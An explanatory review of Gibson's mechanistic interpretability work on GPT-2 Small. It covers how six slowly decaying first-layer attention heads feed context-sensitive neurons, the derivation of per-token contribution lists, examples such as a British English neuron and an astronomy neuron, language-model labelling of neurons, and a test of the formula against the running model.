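
The second measurement compares the denominators at one position, the middle of the context window, across 1,000 random OpenWebText texts. They cluster around a central value for all six heads, but vary most for heads 0, 6 and 8. Gibson attributes this to the local density of stop words, and finds programming texts among the outliers for heads 6 and 8. Other positions give similar results. The paper plots these spreads but does not summarise them in numbers.

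*Positional kernels of attention heads* estimates that, for prose with roughly average keyword density, using a constant denominator causes an error of at most 25 per cent for the worst heads, such as 6 and 8, and much less for the others. This estimate excludes code and unusual prose, so it does not bound the error on OpenWebText as a whole.

Comparisons between heads support the variance formula. According to Gibson's first post, heads 6 and 9 have very similar kernels, but head 9 treats tokens fairly evenly and head 6 does not, and the denominator of head 6 varies more. Since the kernels nearly match, the difference must come from the content factors. Heads 3, 4 and 7 have narrow kernels and unequal content factors, and their denominators vary much more from one position to the next than even those of heads 6 and 8.

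Gibson gives conflicting accounts of which tokens the variable heads favour. In the first post, head 6 favours keywords and head 8 favours stop words. In *Positional kernels of attention heads*, both heads favour keywords, and in the later paper, heads 0, 6 and 8 all favour stop words. An example in the first post fits that post's account. The Bible, which has many line breaks because it is divided into verses, gives a below-average denominator in head 6 and an above-average one in head 8. If both heads favoured the same kind of token, the two denominators would probably move together. The programming texts don't resolve the conflict, since an outlier can lie on either side of the average. Anyone with the weights could resolve it by sorting the vocabulary by content factor.

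The method works the same way whichever account is right, because it measures the denominators and doesn't depend on why they differ. But the reason they differ affects how errors combine. If all three heads attend more to stop words, a text with few of them lowers all three denominators, and the formula understates all three heads' outputs. If head 6 attends more to keywords instead, the formula overstates that head's output for the same text while understating the others'.

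### The calibration text

The constants still need values. Gibson takes them from a single calibration text with an average density of stop words. The procedure is short:

1. Put "the" at the middle position of the calibration text.
2. Calculate $D^h_n$ there for each of the six heads, from the kernels and content factors.
3. Use these six numbers as the denominators for every other text.

It makes sense to choose the calibration text by its stop-word density, because that causes most of the variation in the worst heads. The subject matters much less. The text only sets the scale of each head's output, so it doesn't need to include the topics a neuron responds to. Gibson evaluates the formula on different text to keep the test fair.

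A single text at a single position is still a noisy sample. Gibson's first post defines the constant as the median denominator over many texts, although it also uses one text in practice. The plots already use denominators from 1,000 texts, so taking their medians would take no extra work and would avoid having to judge which text is average. Using a single text does have the advantage of showing how little data the method needs.

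The six constants apply only when "the" is the current token at that position. Another current token has a different query, and therefore different content factors, so it needs its own constants. *Positional kernels of attention heads* uses "the" because it is common and is known to anchor information about context in later layers. Gibson's first post reports that most other current tokens also seem to have consistent denominators across texts, even texts on a subject related to the token. Heads 0 and 2 appear to change most with the current token.

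The accuracy needed depends partly on the model. *Positional kernels of attention heads* argues that denominators vary among texts of the same kind, so the model should tolerate moderate variation. A neuron that detects British English, for example, would be unreliable if a few more stop words could switch it off. This makes it reasonable to accept moderate errors, although the argument rests on an expectation about the model rather than a measurement.

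### Why the weights are not enough

It may seem that one could avoid the calibration text by calculating the expected denominator directly. Under independent draws, its main ingredient is the mean content factor,

$$\mu_h=\sum_{t} p(t)\,f^h_n(t)$$

where $p(t)$ is the frequency of token $t$ in the text. The weights determine every $f^h_n(t)$, but $p(t)$ is a fact about language. Treating all 50,257 tokens as equally frequent would give a rare word fragment as much influence as "the", and the result would describe no real text. This is why *Positional kernels of attention heads* calls its approach "mostly" weights-based.

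Under the independence model, a table of token frequencies would supply the missing information as well as a calibration text, since the order of the tokens does not matter. Gibson concludes more generally in the first post that models often rely on statistical regularities of their input that are not visible in the weights, so one needs at least a few inputs to find the constants in a computation.

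### More than one set of constants

Gibson proposes two refinements for cases where one set of constants fits badly. Someone studying neurons that respond to code could calibrate on a programming text, because code and prose have different denominators. Alternatively, one could group texts by their six denominators and give each group its own constants. This grouping doesn't require deciding what counts as a domain, and it would put a Java manual and an oddly formatted poem together if their denominators were similar.

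Either refinement makes the formula somewhat harder to use. Each set of constants gives a neuron a different list of token contributions, because changing the denominators changes the balance between the six heads. One also has to decide which set applies to a new text. A glance may be enough to identify the text's domain, but assigning it to a group by its denominators requires calculating or estimating them first. At that point one could put the exact values into the formula, so groups are mainly useful for keeping the number of token lists small.

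Gibson's first post describes a more ambitious use of groups in toy models. One would group all possible inputs by denominator value, then use concentration inequalities to bound how likely an input is to fall into each group. This could prove guarantees about a model's performance without enumerating its inputs. Gibson also asks in that post whether the denominator is mostly a function of keyword density. If it is, each constant could become a simple function of the share of stop words in the text, which one can calculate without running the model.

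## Deriving a contribution for each token

Positional kernels, content factors and constant denominators are enough to write the joint effect of the six slowly decaying heads on a neuron as a weighted sum over the text, with one fixed number for each token in the vocabulary. Gibson calls this formula the contextual circuit. Its derivation starts from the six heads' share of the exact pre-activation. Write

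$$v^h_j(t,i)=\frac{(E[t]+P[i])\,W^h_{OV}}{\sigma(t,i)}\cdot w_j$$

for the amount that head $h$ passes to neuron $j$, per unit of attention, from token $t$ at position $i$. Here $\sigma(t,i)$ is the LayerNorm scale of $E[t]+P[i]$. With $\mathcal H$ for the set of six heads, their share is

$$Z_j(n)=\frac{1}{S_n}\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A^h_{n,i}\,v^h_j(t_i,i)$$

Predicting the whole pre-activation still requires adding the neuron's bias, the direct term for the current token and the output of the other six heads.

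### Approximate attention for true attention

The first step replaces each attention weight with the product of kernel and content factor, divided by the text's own softmax denominator:

$$Z_j(n)\approx\frac{1}{S_n}\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathrm{pos}^h_{n,i}\,f^h_n(t_i)}{D^h_n}\,v^h_j(t_i,i)$$

This assumes that the approximate keys produce nearly the right attention pattern. The typical total variation distance of 0.05 limits how far the neuron's input can be off. In the worst case for one head, all the misplaced attention goes to the token with the highest value of $v^h_j$ and comes from the token with the lowest. Therefore

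$$|\text{error}_h|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}^h_n\times\frac{\max_i v^h_j(t_i,i)-\min_i v^h_j(t_i,i)}{S_n}$$

The errors of the six heads can add up. If the distance is 0.05 for every head and the six ranges (after division by $S_n$) sum to 10, the bound is 0.5. A sum of 10 is realistic for the neurons that respond most to context, and the worked example below shows that 0.5 is a large error for them. The bound alone therefore can't justify the approximation, which also requires the errors to average out over many tokens.

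The errors should mostly cancel. Suppose a head spreads its attention over 100 tokens and the approximation gets each weight wrong by 0.001, too high for half the tokens and too low for the rest. The total variation distance is again 0.05. If the direction of each error is unrelated to the token's effect on the neuron, and these effects have a standard deviation of 2, the errors typically add up to about 0.02, far below the bound.

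The error from using one estimated length for every token varies with the token's rarity, because rare tokens tend to have longer embeddings. For a kernel that decays over 50 tokens, the positional score 50 positions back is about 1 lower than at the current position. If a token's true combined length is 20 per cent above the estimate, its score is only 0.83 lower, so the approximation understates its exponentiated score by about 15 per cent. Words that identify a topic are usually rarer than the words around them, so their errors could all be in the same direction.

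### Values without positions

The value vectors still depend on each token's position. The second step treats every token as if it were at the current position $n$, replacing $v^h_j(t_i,i)$ with $v^h_j(t_i,n)$.

Gibson did not do this to the keys, where a separate term keeps the difference between $P[i]$ and $P[n]$. Dropping that term would have made every kernel uniform. The values can do without it, partly because position embeddings change slowly and the kernels put most of their weight within tens of tokens. In addition, the amount that the second step leaves out,

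$$\frac{(P[i]-P[n])\,W^h_{OV}}{\sigma}\cdot w_j,$$

depends on the token only through the LayerNorm scale. Averaged over a long stretch of text, it comes to nearly the same total whatever the text is about. The omission therefore shifts the neuron's input by roughly a constant and has little effect on how the neuron separates one kind of text from another. Gibson's first post keeps this positional part. There the list of token contributions contains only what comes from the token embeddings, and Gibson calculates the position embeddings' effect separately from each head's own kernel.

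The third step replaces $S_n$, the LayerNorm scale before the MLP, with Gibson's function $\hat S$ of the position and the current token. If the true scale in some text is 5 per cent larger than $\hat S$, the formula overstates every contribution in that text by 5 per cent. Running the model on the calibration text would give a value for $\hat S$, which the weights alone don't determine because the scale also depends on what the heads add.

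### One kernel for six heads

At this point each head still has its own kernel, so a token's effect fades at six slightly different rates. The fourth step replaces the six kernels with a single median kernel, $\mathrm{pos}_{n,i}$. The kernel then no longer depends on the head, and the sum over heads can move inside the sum over positions:

$$Z_j(n)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{pos}_{n,i}\left[\frac{1}{\hat S}\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac{f^h_n(t_i)}{D^h_n}\,v^h_j(t_i,n)\right]$$

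This step merges the heads, so their six OV circuits now act as one. For a given position and current token, the bracket depends on the rest of the text only through the six denominators.

Gibson justifies the shared kernel by noting that the six original kernels are similar, and argues that small differences should not matter because each head's output stays close to its average for the text. An average over 40 tokens of an article is much like an average over 60. The argument is weakest just after a change of subject. If the subject changed 50 tokens ago, a kernel that decays over 40 tokens gives 71 per cent of its weight to the new subject, and one that decays over 60 tokens gives it 57 per cent. A shared kernel gives the new subject the same weight for all six heads, so just after the change it will shift to the new subject somewhat too early for some heads and too late for others.

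### Fixing the constants

The fifth step replaces each denominator $D^h_n$ with the constant $c_h$ from the calibration text, which is reasonable because the denominators of these heads are fairly stable. An error in $c_h$ matters most for tokens where the heads' contributions have opposite signs. If one head contributes 8 for a token and another contributes −6, the total is 2. Overstating the first contribution by 10 per cent and understating the second by 10 per cent raises the total to 3.4. Gibson's first post leaves open whether the OV circuits of these heads cancel in this way.

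The last step fixes the current token to "the" and $n$ to the middle of the context window, position 512. The middle is a convenient choice because the first position, whose embedding has an unusual length, is then so far back that a slowly decaying kernel gives it almost no weight. With both fixed, and the subscripts for them dropped, each token in the vocabulary has a single number for each neuron:

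$$\mathrm{contribution}_j(t)=\frac{1}{\hat S}\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac{f^h(t)}{c_h}\,v^h_j(t,n)$$

For all 3,072 neurons this makes about 154 million numbers, which a few matrix multiplications produce without running the model again.

Like the constants, these lists are strictly valid only when "the" is the current token. Head 10 shows this most clearly, because Gibson found that it attends fairly evenly to most tokens but gives extra attention to earlier copies of the current token. The entry for "the" in each list therefore includes a bonus that it would not get if another word were current. Gibson also writes that it would be very strange if the contributions changed much with the position $n$, but does not measure this.

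The contextual circuit is then

$$Z_j\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{pos}_i\;\mathrm{contribution}_j(t_i)$$

The six heads together multiply the token contribution at each position so far by its kernel weight, then add the sum of these products to the neuron's pre-activation.

### A worked example

For illustration, suppose that a token contributes 5 to some neuron and that the kernel decays exponentially with a constant of 50 tokens. The kernel's weight is then about 0.0198 at the current position and shrinks by 2 per cent with each step back.

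This token adds about 0.097 to the pre-activation when it is the previous token, and about 0.036 fifty tokens later. Its effect halves roughly every 35 tokens.

| Situation | Added to the pre-activation |
|---|---|
| One such token, immediately before the current one | 0.097 |
| The same token, 50 tokens later | 0.036 |
| Such tokens make up 5 per cent of the text, evenly spread, for the last 50 tokens only | 0.16 |
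| The same share throughout a long text | 0.25 |

The last row is 5 per cent of 5, because the kernel weights sum to 1. A single striking word therefore adds little to the sum. If striking words keep appearing, the sum rises further and reaches 95 per cent of its final level after about 150 tokens. The sum can never exceed the largest contribution in the text, however long the text is.

The 0.25 is half the worst-case error of 0.5 from the first step. If the errors in the attention patterns combined in the worst way, they could overwhelm the signal, so the formula depends on them averaging out.

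The signal also fluctuates even when the formula is exact. If each token independently has a 5 per cent chance of being one of these words, the sum varies around 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Real words come in clusters, which makes the variation larger. In a real text on the neuron's topic, the sum would include many different tokens with positive contributions and a few with negative ones. It would also include many common words with small contributions. If the other 95 per cent of the tokens contribute −0.1 each on average, they reduce the sum by almost 0.1, which is more than a third of what the topic words added.

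### Extended embeddings

The neuron's input weights enter the token contribution only at the end, as a dot product. Without them, what remains is a vector of 768 numbers for each token:

$$\mathrm{contribution}_j(t)=\frac{e(t)\cdot w_j}{\hat S},\qquad e(t)=\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac{f^h(t)}{c_h}\,\frac{(E[t]+P[n])\,W^h_{OV}}{\sigma(t,n)}$$

Gibson describes $e(t)$ as an "extended embedding" of the token, suited to classifying the context. (In the first post, $e(t)$ leaves out $P[n]$.) On this reading, the six heads together look up one vector for each recent token and write a decaying average of these vectors into the residual stream. Each of the 3,072 neurons then reads the same average along its own direction.

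If each token's vector had its own dimension and the kernel were uniform, the average would be a list of token frequencies. This is the "bag of words" of older text classifiers, which records how often each word occurs and ignores word order. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* notes that the residual stream has only 768 dimensions for 50,257 tokens, but says this should do little harm because any one text shows only a few contextual features. The combined output of six heads is limited further, to at most 384 dimensions, because each head's value vectors have 64 entries. Very different mixtures of tokens can therefore produce the same average, and no neuron can recover the word counts from it.

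The term "embedding" is only an analogy when applied to extended embeddings. The model looks up an ordinary embedding in a table, and the result is the same wherever the token occurs. The model stores no such table for extended embeddings, and each $e(t)$ is a by-product of six separate heads that changes with the current token and the calibration text.

The averaging limits the information a first-layer neuron receives from distant text. As Gibson notes, a language, a style or a sentiment can affect the average only if it changes the mixture of tokens. Two subjects with similar vocabularies, such as mathematics in general and topology, produce similar averages by default. Reordering the last 50 tokens changes the result only through the kernel's decay, so these heads could not usefully distinguish "man bites dog" from "dog bites man". The averaging also makes a topic's strength vary with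 position in the text. Near the start, much of the attention goes to the end-of-text token that opens the sequence. If that token takes half of the attention, the average contains about half as much of the topic as it will later on.

Other researchers had described attention heads as bags of words before Gibson. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through BERT, a language model whose heads can attend to later as well as earlier words. They measured how widely each of its 144 heads spread its attention. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, typically put no more than 10 per cent of their attention on any one word, and Clark and colleagues describe their output as roughly a "bag-of-vectors" for the sentence. A contribution list requires a given word to have the same effect in every text. Their measurement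 doesn't establish this, because it covers only the breadth of the final attention pattern and doesn't separate position from content.

*Analyzing Transformer Dynamics as Movement through Embedding Space* (Singh, 2023) comes closer to Gibson's formula. Singh studied T5 models, in which each head adds a learned number to every attention score according to the distance between the two tokens. Singh found these numbers large enough to influence the attention weights significantly, and described the head's output as a position-weighted bag of words. (Singh calls the raw numbers the "position kernel", whereas the positional kernel here is their counterpart after the softmax.) In T5, position affects the weights of the average but is not part of the vectors being averaged. GPT-2 adds position embeddings to the vectors, so its heads pass on some information about position, which the second step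 of Gibson's derivation removes.

### Evidence for and against a context

Gibson's other reading of the formula treats the neuron as a classifier. *Positional kernels of attention heads* describes the token contributions as allowing "a kind of Naive Bayes classification of the text". A Naive Bayes classifier decides whether a text belongs to a class $C$, such as British English, by adding up evidence from its words. Its score is the logarithm of the odds:

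$$\log\frac{P(C\mid t_1,\dots,t_n)}{P(\text{not }C\mid t_1,\dots,t_n)}=\log\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t_i\mid C)}{p(t_i\mid\text{not }C)}$$

The first term on the right is the log odds of the class before reading any words. Each word then raises the log odds if it is more common in the class than outside it, and lowers them if it is less common. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent once the class is known.

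The neuron resembles a naive Bayes classifier. A token with a positive contribution counts as evidence for the context, and one with a negative contribution counts as evidence against it. The neuron's bias has a role similar to the prior odds, since a negative bias means that the evidence has to exceed a threshold before the neuron becomes active. The contextual circuit also shares the best-known weakness of naive Bayes, which is that it treats tokens as independent. The two words of "United Kingdom" nearly always occur together, so the second adds little information, but both methods count it in full.

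Unlike a Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each token, the attention heads average it. Suppose that "colour" is 100 times as common in British texts as in others. Each occurrence then adds 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) to the classifier's score, and the tenth adds as much as the first. The classifier's confidence therefore keeps growing over a long text with a constant share of British spellings. In the contextual circuit, the same share gives the same result after 300 tokens as after 900, because older evidence fades as fast as new evidence arrives.

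The average can be rewritten as a fading sum, in which each new token adds about one fiftieth of its contribution. There is no reason to read the pre-activation literally as log odds, because it goes through GELU, not a function that turns log odds into a probability, and later layers can rescale the result. Under that literal reading, a new token with a contribution of 5 would raise the odds by only about 10 per cent.

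The derivation also doesn't imply that the contributions are proportional to log ratios of word frequencies. It shows that the neuron receives a weighted sum of fixed amounts, but not that training sets those amounts as Naive Bayes would. One could test this for British English by measuring each token's frequency in British and American texts and comparing the log ratios with the neuron's list of contributions. An exact match is unlikely, because a set of Naive Bayes classifiers can have a separate list of word scores for every class, whereas the 3,072 neurons all read from an average with at most 384 dimensions. Every neuron's list is therefore a linear combination of the same 384 or fewer lists, and some entries may be there only because another neuron uses them.

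## Finding neurons that respond to context and reading their token lists

Nobody could read the contribution lists of all 3,072 first-layer neurons, so the next task is to find the neurons on which the six slowly decaying heads have a strong effect. Gibson's search has four steps:

1. Calculate every token's contribution to every neuron, with "the" as the current token in the middle of the context window.
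2. Sort each neuron's contributions by size, ignoring their signs, and take the 20th largest as the neuron's score.
3. Keep the neurons that score above 5.0.
4. Read the tokens at both ends of each remaining list, the most positive and the most negative.

Using the 20th largest contribution keeps a neuron from qualifying because of a few outlier tokens. The score ignores signs, so a neuron can qualify based only on tokens with negative contributions.

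Gibson set the cut-off to select at least 100 neurons, and it has no theoretical basis. The number of neurons that pass depends partly on the calibration text. If the softmax denominators for all six heads were 10 per cent lower on another text, every contribution would rise by 11 per cent, and a neuron with a score of 4.6 would pass.

In the second post, Gibson applies the same cut-off to each neuron's largest contribution and reports about 100 neurons. The later paper claims hundreds. Its appendix lists 155, or 5 per cent of the layer, in 154 labelled entries, one of which covers two neurons. The appendix leaves out an unstated number of unclear or offensive neurons. The post's rule should keep at least as many neurons as the paper's, because a neuron with 20 contributions above 5.0 must also have its largest above 5.0. The post's count may be lower because it includes only positive contributions,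 or because the scale of the contributions changed between the two versions.

A bigger limitation is that the score ignores how often tokens occur. In the earlier example, tokens that contribute 5 each and make up 5 per cent of a text add 0.25 to the pre-activation. For another neuron, common words that make up 30 per cent of chatty writing might contribute 1 each. They add more, 0.3, but the neuron scores only 1, so the search rejects it. The search therefore favours contexts with a distinctive vocabulary, and can miss a neuron that detects a style from small shifts in common words.

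### Neuron 704: Commonwealth and American English

The top 50 tokens for neuron 704 include "UK", "London", "colour", "behaviour", "whilst" and "NHS". The bottom 50 include "color", "behavior", "gotten", "mom", "Texas" and "baseball". Gibson concludes that the neuron activates on Commonwealth rather than American English.

Some of the top tokens are word fragments, "recogn", "emphas", "organis" and "summar", which can be explained by how GPT-2 splits words. "Recognize" is a single token and appears near the bottom of the list. The British "recognise" probably has no single token, so the model receives "recogn" followed by an ending. The fragment therefore indicates British spelling, even though both spellings contain its letters.

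Every published list runs from common tokens to rare ones, as GPT-2's vocabulary does, so the tokens are probably in vocabulary order rather than ranked by the size of their contributions. The first token on a list may not be the strongest.

It's also unclear whether neuron 704 detects text written in a variety of English or text about a part of the world. "Favour" and "whilst" suggest the first, while "Manchester", "Sydney" and "BBC" suggest the second. The two usually occur together. One could separate them by taking an American article about Liverpool, changing only its spellings to British ones, and measuring how much the pre-activation rises. The contribution list already predicts the size of this change.

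Neuron 704 did not activate on the calibration text, which Gibson takes as proof that the discovery came from the weights. This is largely right, because the six denominators taken from that text contain no information about British words.

### Neuron 300: the same context with the opposite output

Neuron 300 also responds to British text. According to Gibson's first post, its output points in the opposite direction to neuron 704's, and the two may partly cancel to keep their total output from growing too large.

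This could work through different thresholds. Suppose the two neurons are equally strong and respond to the same evidence, but one needs more of it to activate. As British words accumulate, the output of the neuron with the lower threshold grows. Once the other neuron activates, it cancels any further growth, and the total levels off. Whether neurons 300 and 704 do this depends on their biases and output weights.

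A token list describes only a neuron's input. Two neurons with nearly the same list can have opposite effects on the rest of the model, so the list alone can't show how the model uses that input.

### Neurons 508 and 1621: a plain topic and a mixed one

Neuron 508 is easy to interpret. Its top tokens include "Jupiter", "telescope", "galaxies" and "Hubble", and Gibson describes it as active on astronomy texts. The ambiguous tokens "Curiosity", "Horizons", "Voyager" and "Milky" support this interpretation because they have little in common besides occurring in the names of spacecraft or of our galaxy.

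Neuron 1621 is harder to interpret. The paper labels it "Military History" and lists top tokens including "battle", "troops", "Captain" and "prisoners". Gibson's first post labels it "19-20th century conflict?" and also reports the years 1917, 1918, 1942, 1943 and 1944 among the top tokens, which suggest the two world wars. Gibson notes that "Sherman" fits poorly because he was a general in the American Civil War. However, Sherman was also the name of an American tank in the Second World War.

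After looking at the bottom of the list too, Gibson suspected that the neuron combines two things: it responds to war and against the 21st century. To see why this matters, suppose that each token's contribution is its association with war minus its association with the present century. (The numbers are made up.)

| Token | War | 21st century | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| regiment | 6 | 0 | 6 |
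| drone | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| smartphone | 0 | 6 | −6 |

The top of the list would contain old military words, and the bottom would contain modern civilian ones. An article about drone strikes would barely affect the neuron, because words like "drone" would be in the middle of the list, among thousands of tokens unrelated to war. Someone who read only the top would wrongly expect the neuron to respond to any war reporting.

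In the first post, Gibson suggests looking for an automatic way to split such lists, perhaps with singular value decomposition, which would rewrite all the lists as mixtures of a smaller set of shared ones. Gibson also notes that the directions the heads construct need not line up with single neurons. Goodfire, an interpretability company, makes the more general point that neurons, attention heads and layers don't always correspond to individual, interpretable computations.

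### Labels from a language model

Gibson used DeepSeek R1, a language model released in 2025, to label the 154 entries. The model received the top 50 tokens for each neuron and a prompt asking what topic the neuron relates to. In the prompt, Gibson described the contributions as performing a Naive Bayes classification. He also instructed the model to leave out inappropriate or offensive neurons, reject neurons with many glitch tokens, omit the bottom tokens if they were generic, and list any tokens that seemed out of place under "leniencies".

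Glitch tokens are strings that hardly look like words, such as "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", which appears in the list for neuron 985 ("Fantasy Literature"). Rejecting neurons whose lists are mostly glitch tokens is sensible, but the rule could also remove informative neurons. The prompt's description covers tokens that don't seem like common words, so many of the British fragments in neuron 704's list would count as glitches.

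Gibson found that most neurons above the cut-off correspond to topics. The published list can't confirm this, because it includes only the neurons that passed the filter and doesn't give the number rejected. A neuron missing from the list may still correspond to a topic. Neuron 1710 has no entry, but Gibson uses it elsewhere as an example of a neuron that activates on religious texts.

Gibson deliberately excluded several offensive neurons, which seem to encode stereotypes about gender, race and other protected characteristics. Not printing their token lists is understandable, but these neurons would particularly interest anyone auditing the model for bias, and leaving them out makes the layer look more neatly organized by subject than it is.

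Both Gibson and DeepSeek R1 labelled neuron 704, which allows a small test of the labels. Gibson called it "Commonwealth vs American English", and DeepSeek R1 called it "UK Culture and Governance", which doesn't capture the spelling difference. The appendix prints the British tokens without the American ones, in a joint entry for neurons 300 and 704. None of the 154 entries lists any bottom tokens. In the entry for neuron 1621, they are dismissed as generic, although they led Gibson to suspect a second component.

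Some explanations cite tokens that don't appear in the lists printed beside them, such as "mana" for neuron 1784 ("Card Game Mechanics") and "Reuters" for neuron 2361 ("News Reporting"). Both topics still look right, but the errors suggest that DeepSeek R1 chose a familiar theme and then added words that usually go with it.

Other labels fit their token lists poorly. Neuron 1382 is labeled "Medical Symptoms and Conditions", but only about five of its 33 printed tokens are medical. The rest include "famous", "surprising", "Genius" and "strikingly". Neuron 1908 is labeled "Social Issues and Events", but its list contains "which", "who", "when" and "having".

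The topics also overlap heavily. Fourteen labels contain the word "Programming", and neurons 28 and 861 are both labeled "Programming Syntax". So the 155 neurons cover fewer than 155 distinct contexts, and the labels don't show how neurons with the same label differ.

Above all, the labels need a blind test. For example, one could give a second reader a label and ten token lists and ask which list the label describes. One could also mix in lists from random directions. Each neuron reads the heads' combined output along one direction, but if embeddings of related words lie close together, even a random direction might have related words at the top of its list. If the real neurons' lists are not clearly more coherent than the random ones, their coherence is evidence about the embeddings, not the neurons.

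### Methods that run the model over a corpus

Gibson compares the search with two earlier methods that both collect neuron activations over many texts. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues used sparse probing in 2023 to find context-sensitive neurons in a range of language models. A sparse probe is a classifier limited to a few neurons. The researcher chooses a property, such as whether a text is in French, labels texts accordingly, and checks which few neurons best predict the label. Unlike a token list, this measures how well a neuron separates two kinds of text, but the researcher has to think of the property first, which Gibson's search doesn't require.

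Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the explanations in the same year. A language model reads passages with a neuron's activations marked and writes a short explanation. A model then uses only the explanation to predict the activations on further text, and the explanation is scored by how well the predictions match the real activations. DeepSeek R1's labels have no such score, but it would be easy to add one, since a model could use a label like "Astronomy and Space Science" to predict which texts should activate the neuron.

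The later paper *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points by correlating the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs, but these neurons usually had clear interpretations. It is therefore still unclear whether neuron 704 reflects something GPT-2 reliably learns or an accident of one training run. Running Gibson's search on all five models and comparing the token lists could help answer this with little compute, since all of Gibson's experiments together took less than ten minutes on a single graphics processor.

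Other researchers look for directions instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active "features" at a time, each with its own direction. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* applied this method to attention layers in models with up to 2 billion parameters and found several families of features, including some for long-range context. The method could in principle find separate features for war and the 21st century, which neuron 1621 mixes. But it needs a large set of activations for training, and Gibson objects that it treats the layers as black boxes and so gives little insight into how the model constructs a feature.

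Autoencoders do not solve the labelling problem either. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues autoencoder features, lists a GPT-2 Small feature with two automatic explanations from different models. One refers to people or things associated with Britain, and the other to British identity and context. Whether the feature responds to British subjects or to British English is unclear from both, as it is from DeepSeek R1's label for neuron 704.

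### Does the method avoid the interpretability illusion?

In 2021, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described an illusion in the language model BERT. The passages that activate a neuron most strongly can seem to share one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. Gibson claims that the contextual circuit is less vulnerable to this illusion.

The claim holds for the part of the illusion caused by the choice of corpus, because the formula covers the whole vocabulary. The calibration text can still shift the balance between the six heads. One can check for this by repeating the calculation with a few other texts and counting how many of the top 50 tokens stay the same.

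Fixing the current token is a more serious restriction. Each list applies only when that token is "the", and the neuron might have a somewhat different list at a noun or a comma. Repeating the search with ten common tokens would show how much the lists change, and wouldn't require a corpus either.

Neither check would help with the habit of reading only the few corpus passages with the highest activations, or only the top 50 of 50,257 tokens (0.1 per cent) in a token list. The top of a token list, like the top passages in a corpus, can suggest a simple concept when the whole list is more complicated, as with neuron 1621.

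Token lists can be more misleading than top passages because they ignore how often each token occurs, whereas passages contain words in their natural proportions. If the top 50 tokens rarely occur, most of the variation in a neuron's pre-activation may come from common tokens with modest contributions. Multiplying each token's contribution by its frequency would show which tokens matter in practice, but this requires frequencies from a corpus.

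## Checking the formula against the running model

A contribution list can look convincing and still predict a neuron's input badly. To measure how well the contextual circuit works, Gibson compared its predictions with what the six slowly decaying heads add to a neuron when the model runs. The test has five steps:

1. Take the six softmax denominators from the calibration text, and leave that text out of the evaluation.
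2. Replace the token at the tested position with "the", and keep the rest of the text.
3. Run the model on the changed text and add up the outputs of the six heads at that position.
4. Take the dot product of this sum with the neuron's input weights. This is the true contribution.
5. Compare it with the prediction, the kernel-weighted sum of token contributions.

Each tested position needs its own changed text, but the change has little effect on the first layer's keys and values. These depend only on their own token and position, so putting "the" at position 300 leaves those of the 299 earlier tokens unchanged.

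Gibson's description of the true contribution doesn't mention the LayerNorm before the MLP, which divides the heads' output by a scale factor in the real model. If both sides of the comparison used the same estimate of that factor, the test doesn't measure the error in the estimate.

On 1,000 random texts from OpenWebText, the context-sensitive neurons had a median correlation of 0.9485 between predicted and actual values, and a median FVU of 0.1426. Gibson reasonably concludes that the formula is reliable enough to find the qualitative role of these neurons.

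### What the two figures mean

The correlation ignores errors of level and scale. If the formula predicted exactly twice the true contribution plus 3, the correlation would still be 1. The FVU counts these errors, so comparing the two figures gives a rough idea of how large they are. Write $r$ for the correlation, $s$ for the standard deviation of the true contributions, $k$ for the standard deviation of the predictions divided by $s$, and $b$ for the average error. Then

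$$\mathrm{FVU}=(1-r^2)+(k-r)^2+\left(\frac{b}{s}\right)^2$$

The first term is the error that would remain after optimally rescaling and shifting the predictions. With a correlation of 0.9485, it is 0.10. The other two terms, for scale and level, must add up to the remaining 0.04 or so.

If the 0.04 came entirely from an error in level, the predictions would be too high or too low by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. If it came entirely from an error in scale, they would vary about 15 per cent more or about 26 per cent less than the true values. This comparison is rough because the correlation and the FVU are both medians and may come from different neurons.

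Gibson reports a small systematic bias in some neurons and has no explanation for it. The cause may be the positional part of the value vectors, which the derivation leaves out and which is nearly the same for every text. One could check this by calculating the missing part from each head's kernel and adding it back.

An FVU of 0.14 still means a typical (root-mean-square) error of 38 per cent of the standard deviation of the true contributions. The formula is better at ranking texts than at predicting their exact contributions. If predictions and true values followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9485, the formula would put about 90 per cent of random pairs of texts in the right order.

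The true distribution is probably lopsided, however, since few web pages are about astronomy. Suppose that 5 per cent of texts are on a neuron's topic, that their contributions are 2 higher on average, and that contributions within each group have a standard deviation of 0.15. A formula that detected only the topic would reach a correlation of about 0.95. So the median correlation is compatible with a formula that separates topics well but can't distinguish a slightly astronomical text from a very astronomical one. Calculating correlations separately for texts on and off the topic would show whether the formula also captures differences within each group.

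### Astronomy, the Bible and price lists

Gibson also plotted individual neurons on pairs of texts, one that should activate the neuron and one control. The prediction fits well for neuron 508, the astronomy neuron. Gibson attributes this to the typical density of stop words in both texts, which makes the denominators from the calibration text suitable for them.

For neuron 1710, which activates on religious texts, the formula systematically underestimates the contribution on the Bible. Gibson attributes this to the Bible's abnormal stop-word density. The underestimate suggests that the Bible's true denominators are below the constants for the heads that matter most to this neuron. Gibson had earlier found that the Bible lowers the denominator of head 6 and raises that of head 8, so the errors from these two heads would be in opposite directions for this neuron, and the net result would depend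 on how much each head contributes.

This kind of underestimate does limited harm, because the Bible would still stand out from ordinary prose. But the underestimate could matter for a neuron close to its threshold.

Gibson's other two plots show neuron 300 on British English and neuron 1498 on code, but Gibson doesn't comment on how well the formula fits either one. Code is the harder case because its denominators are unusual.

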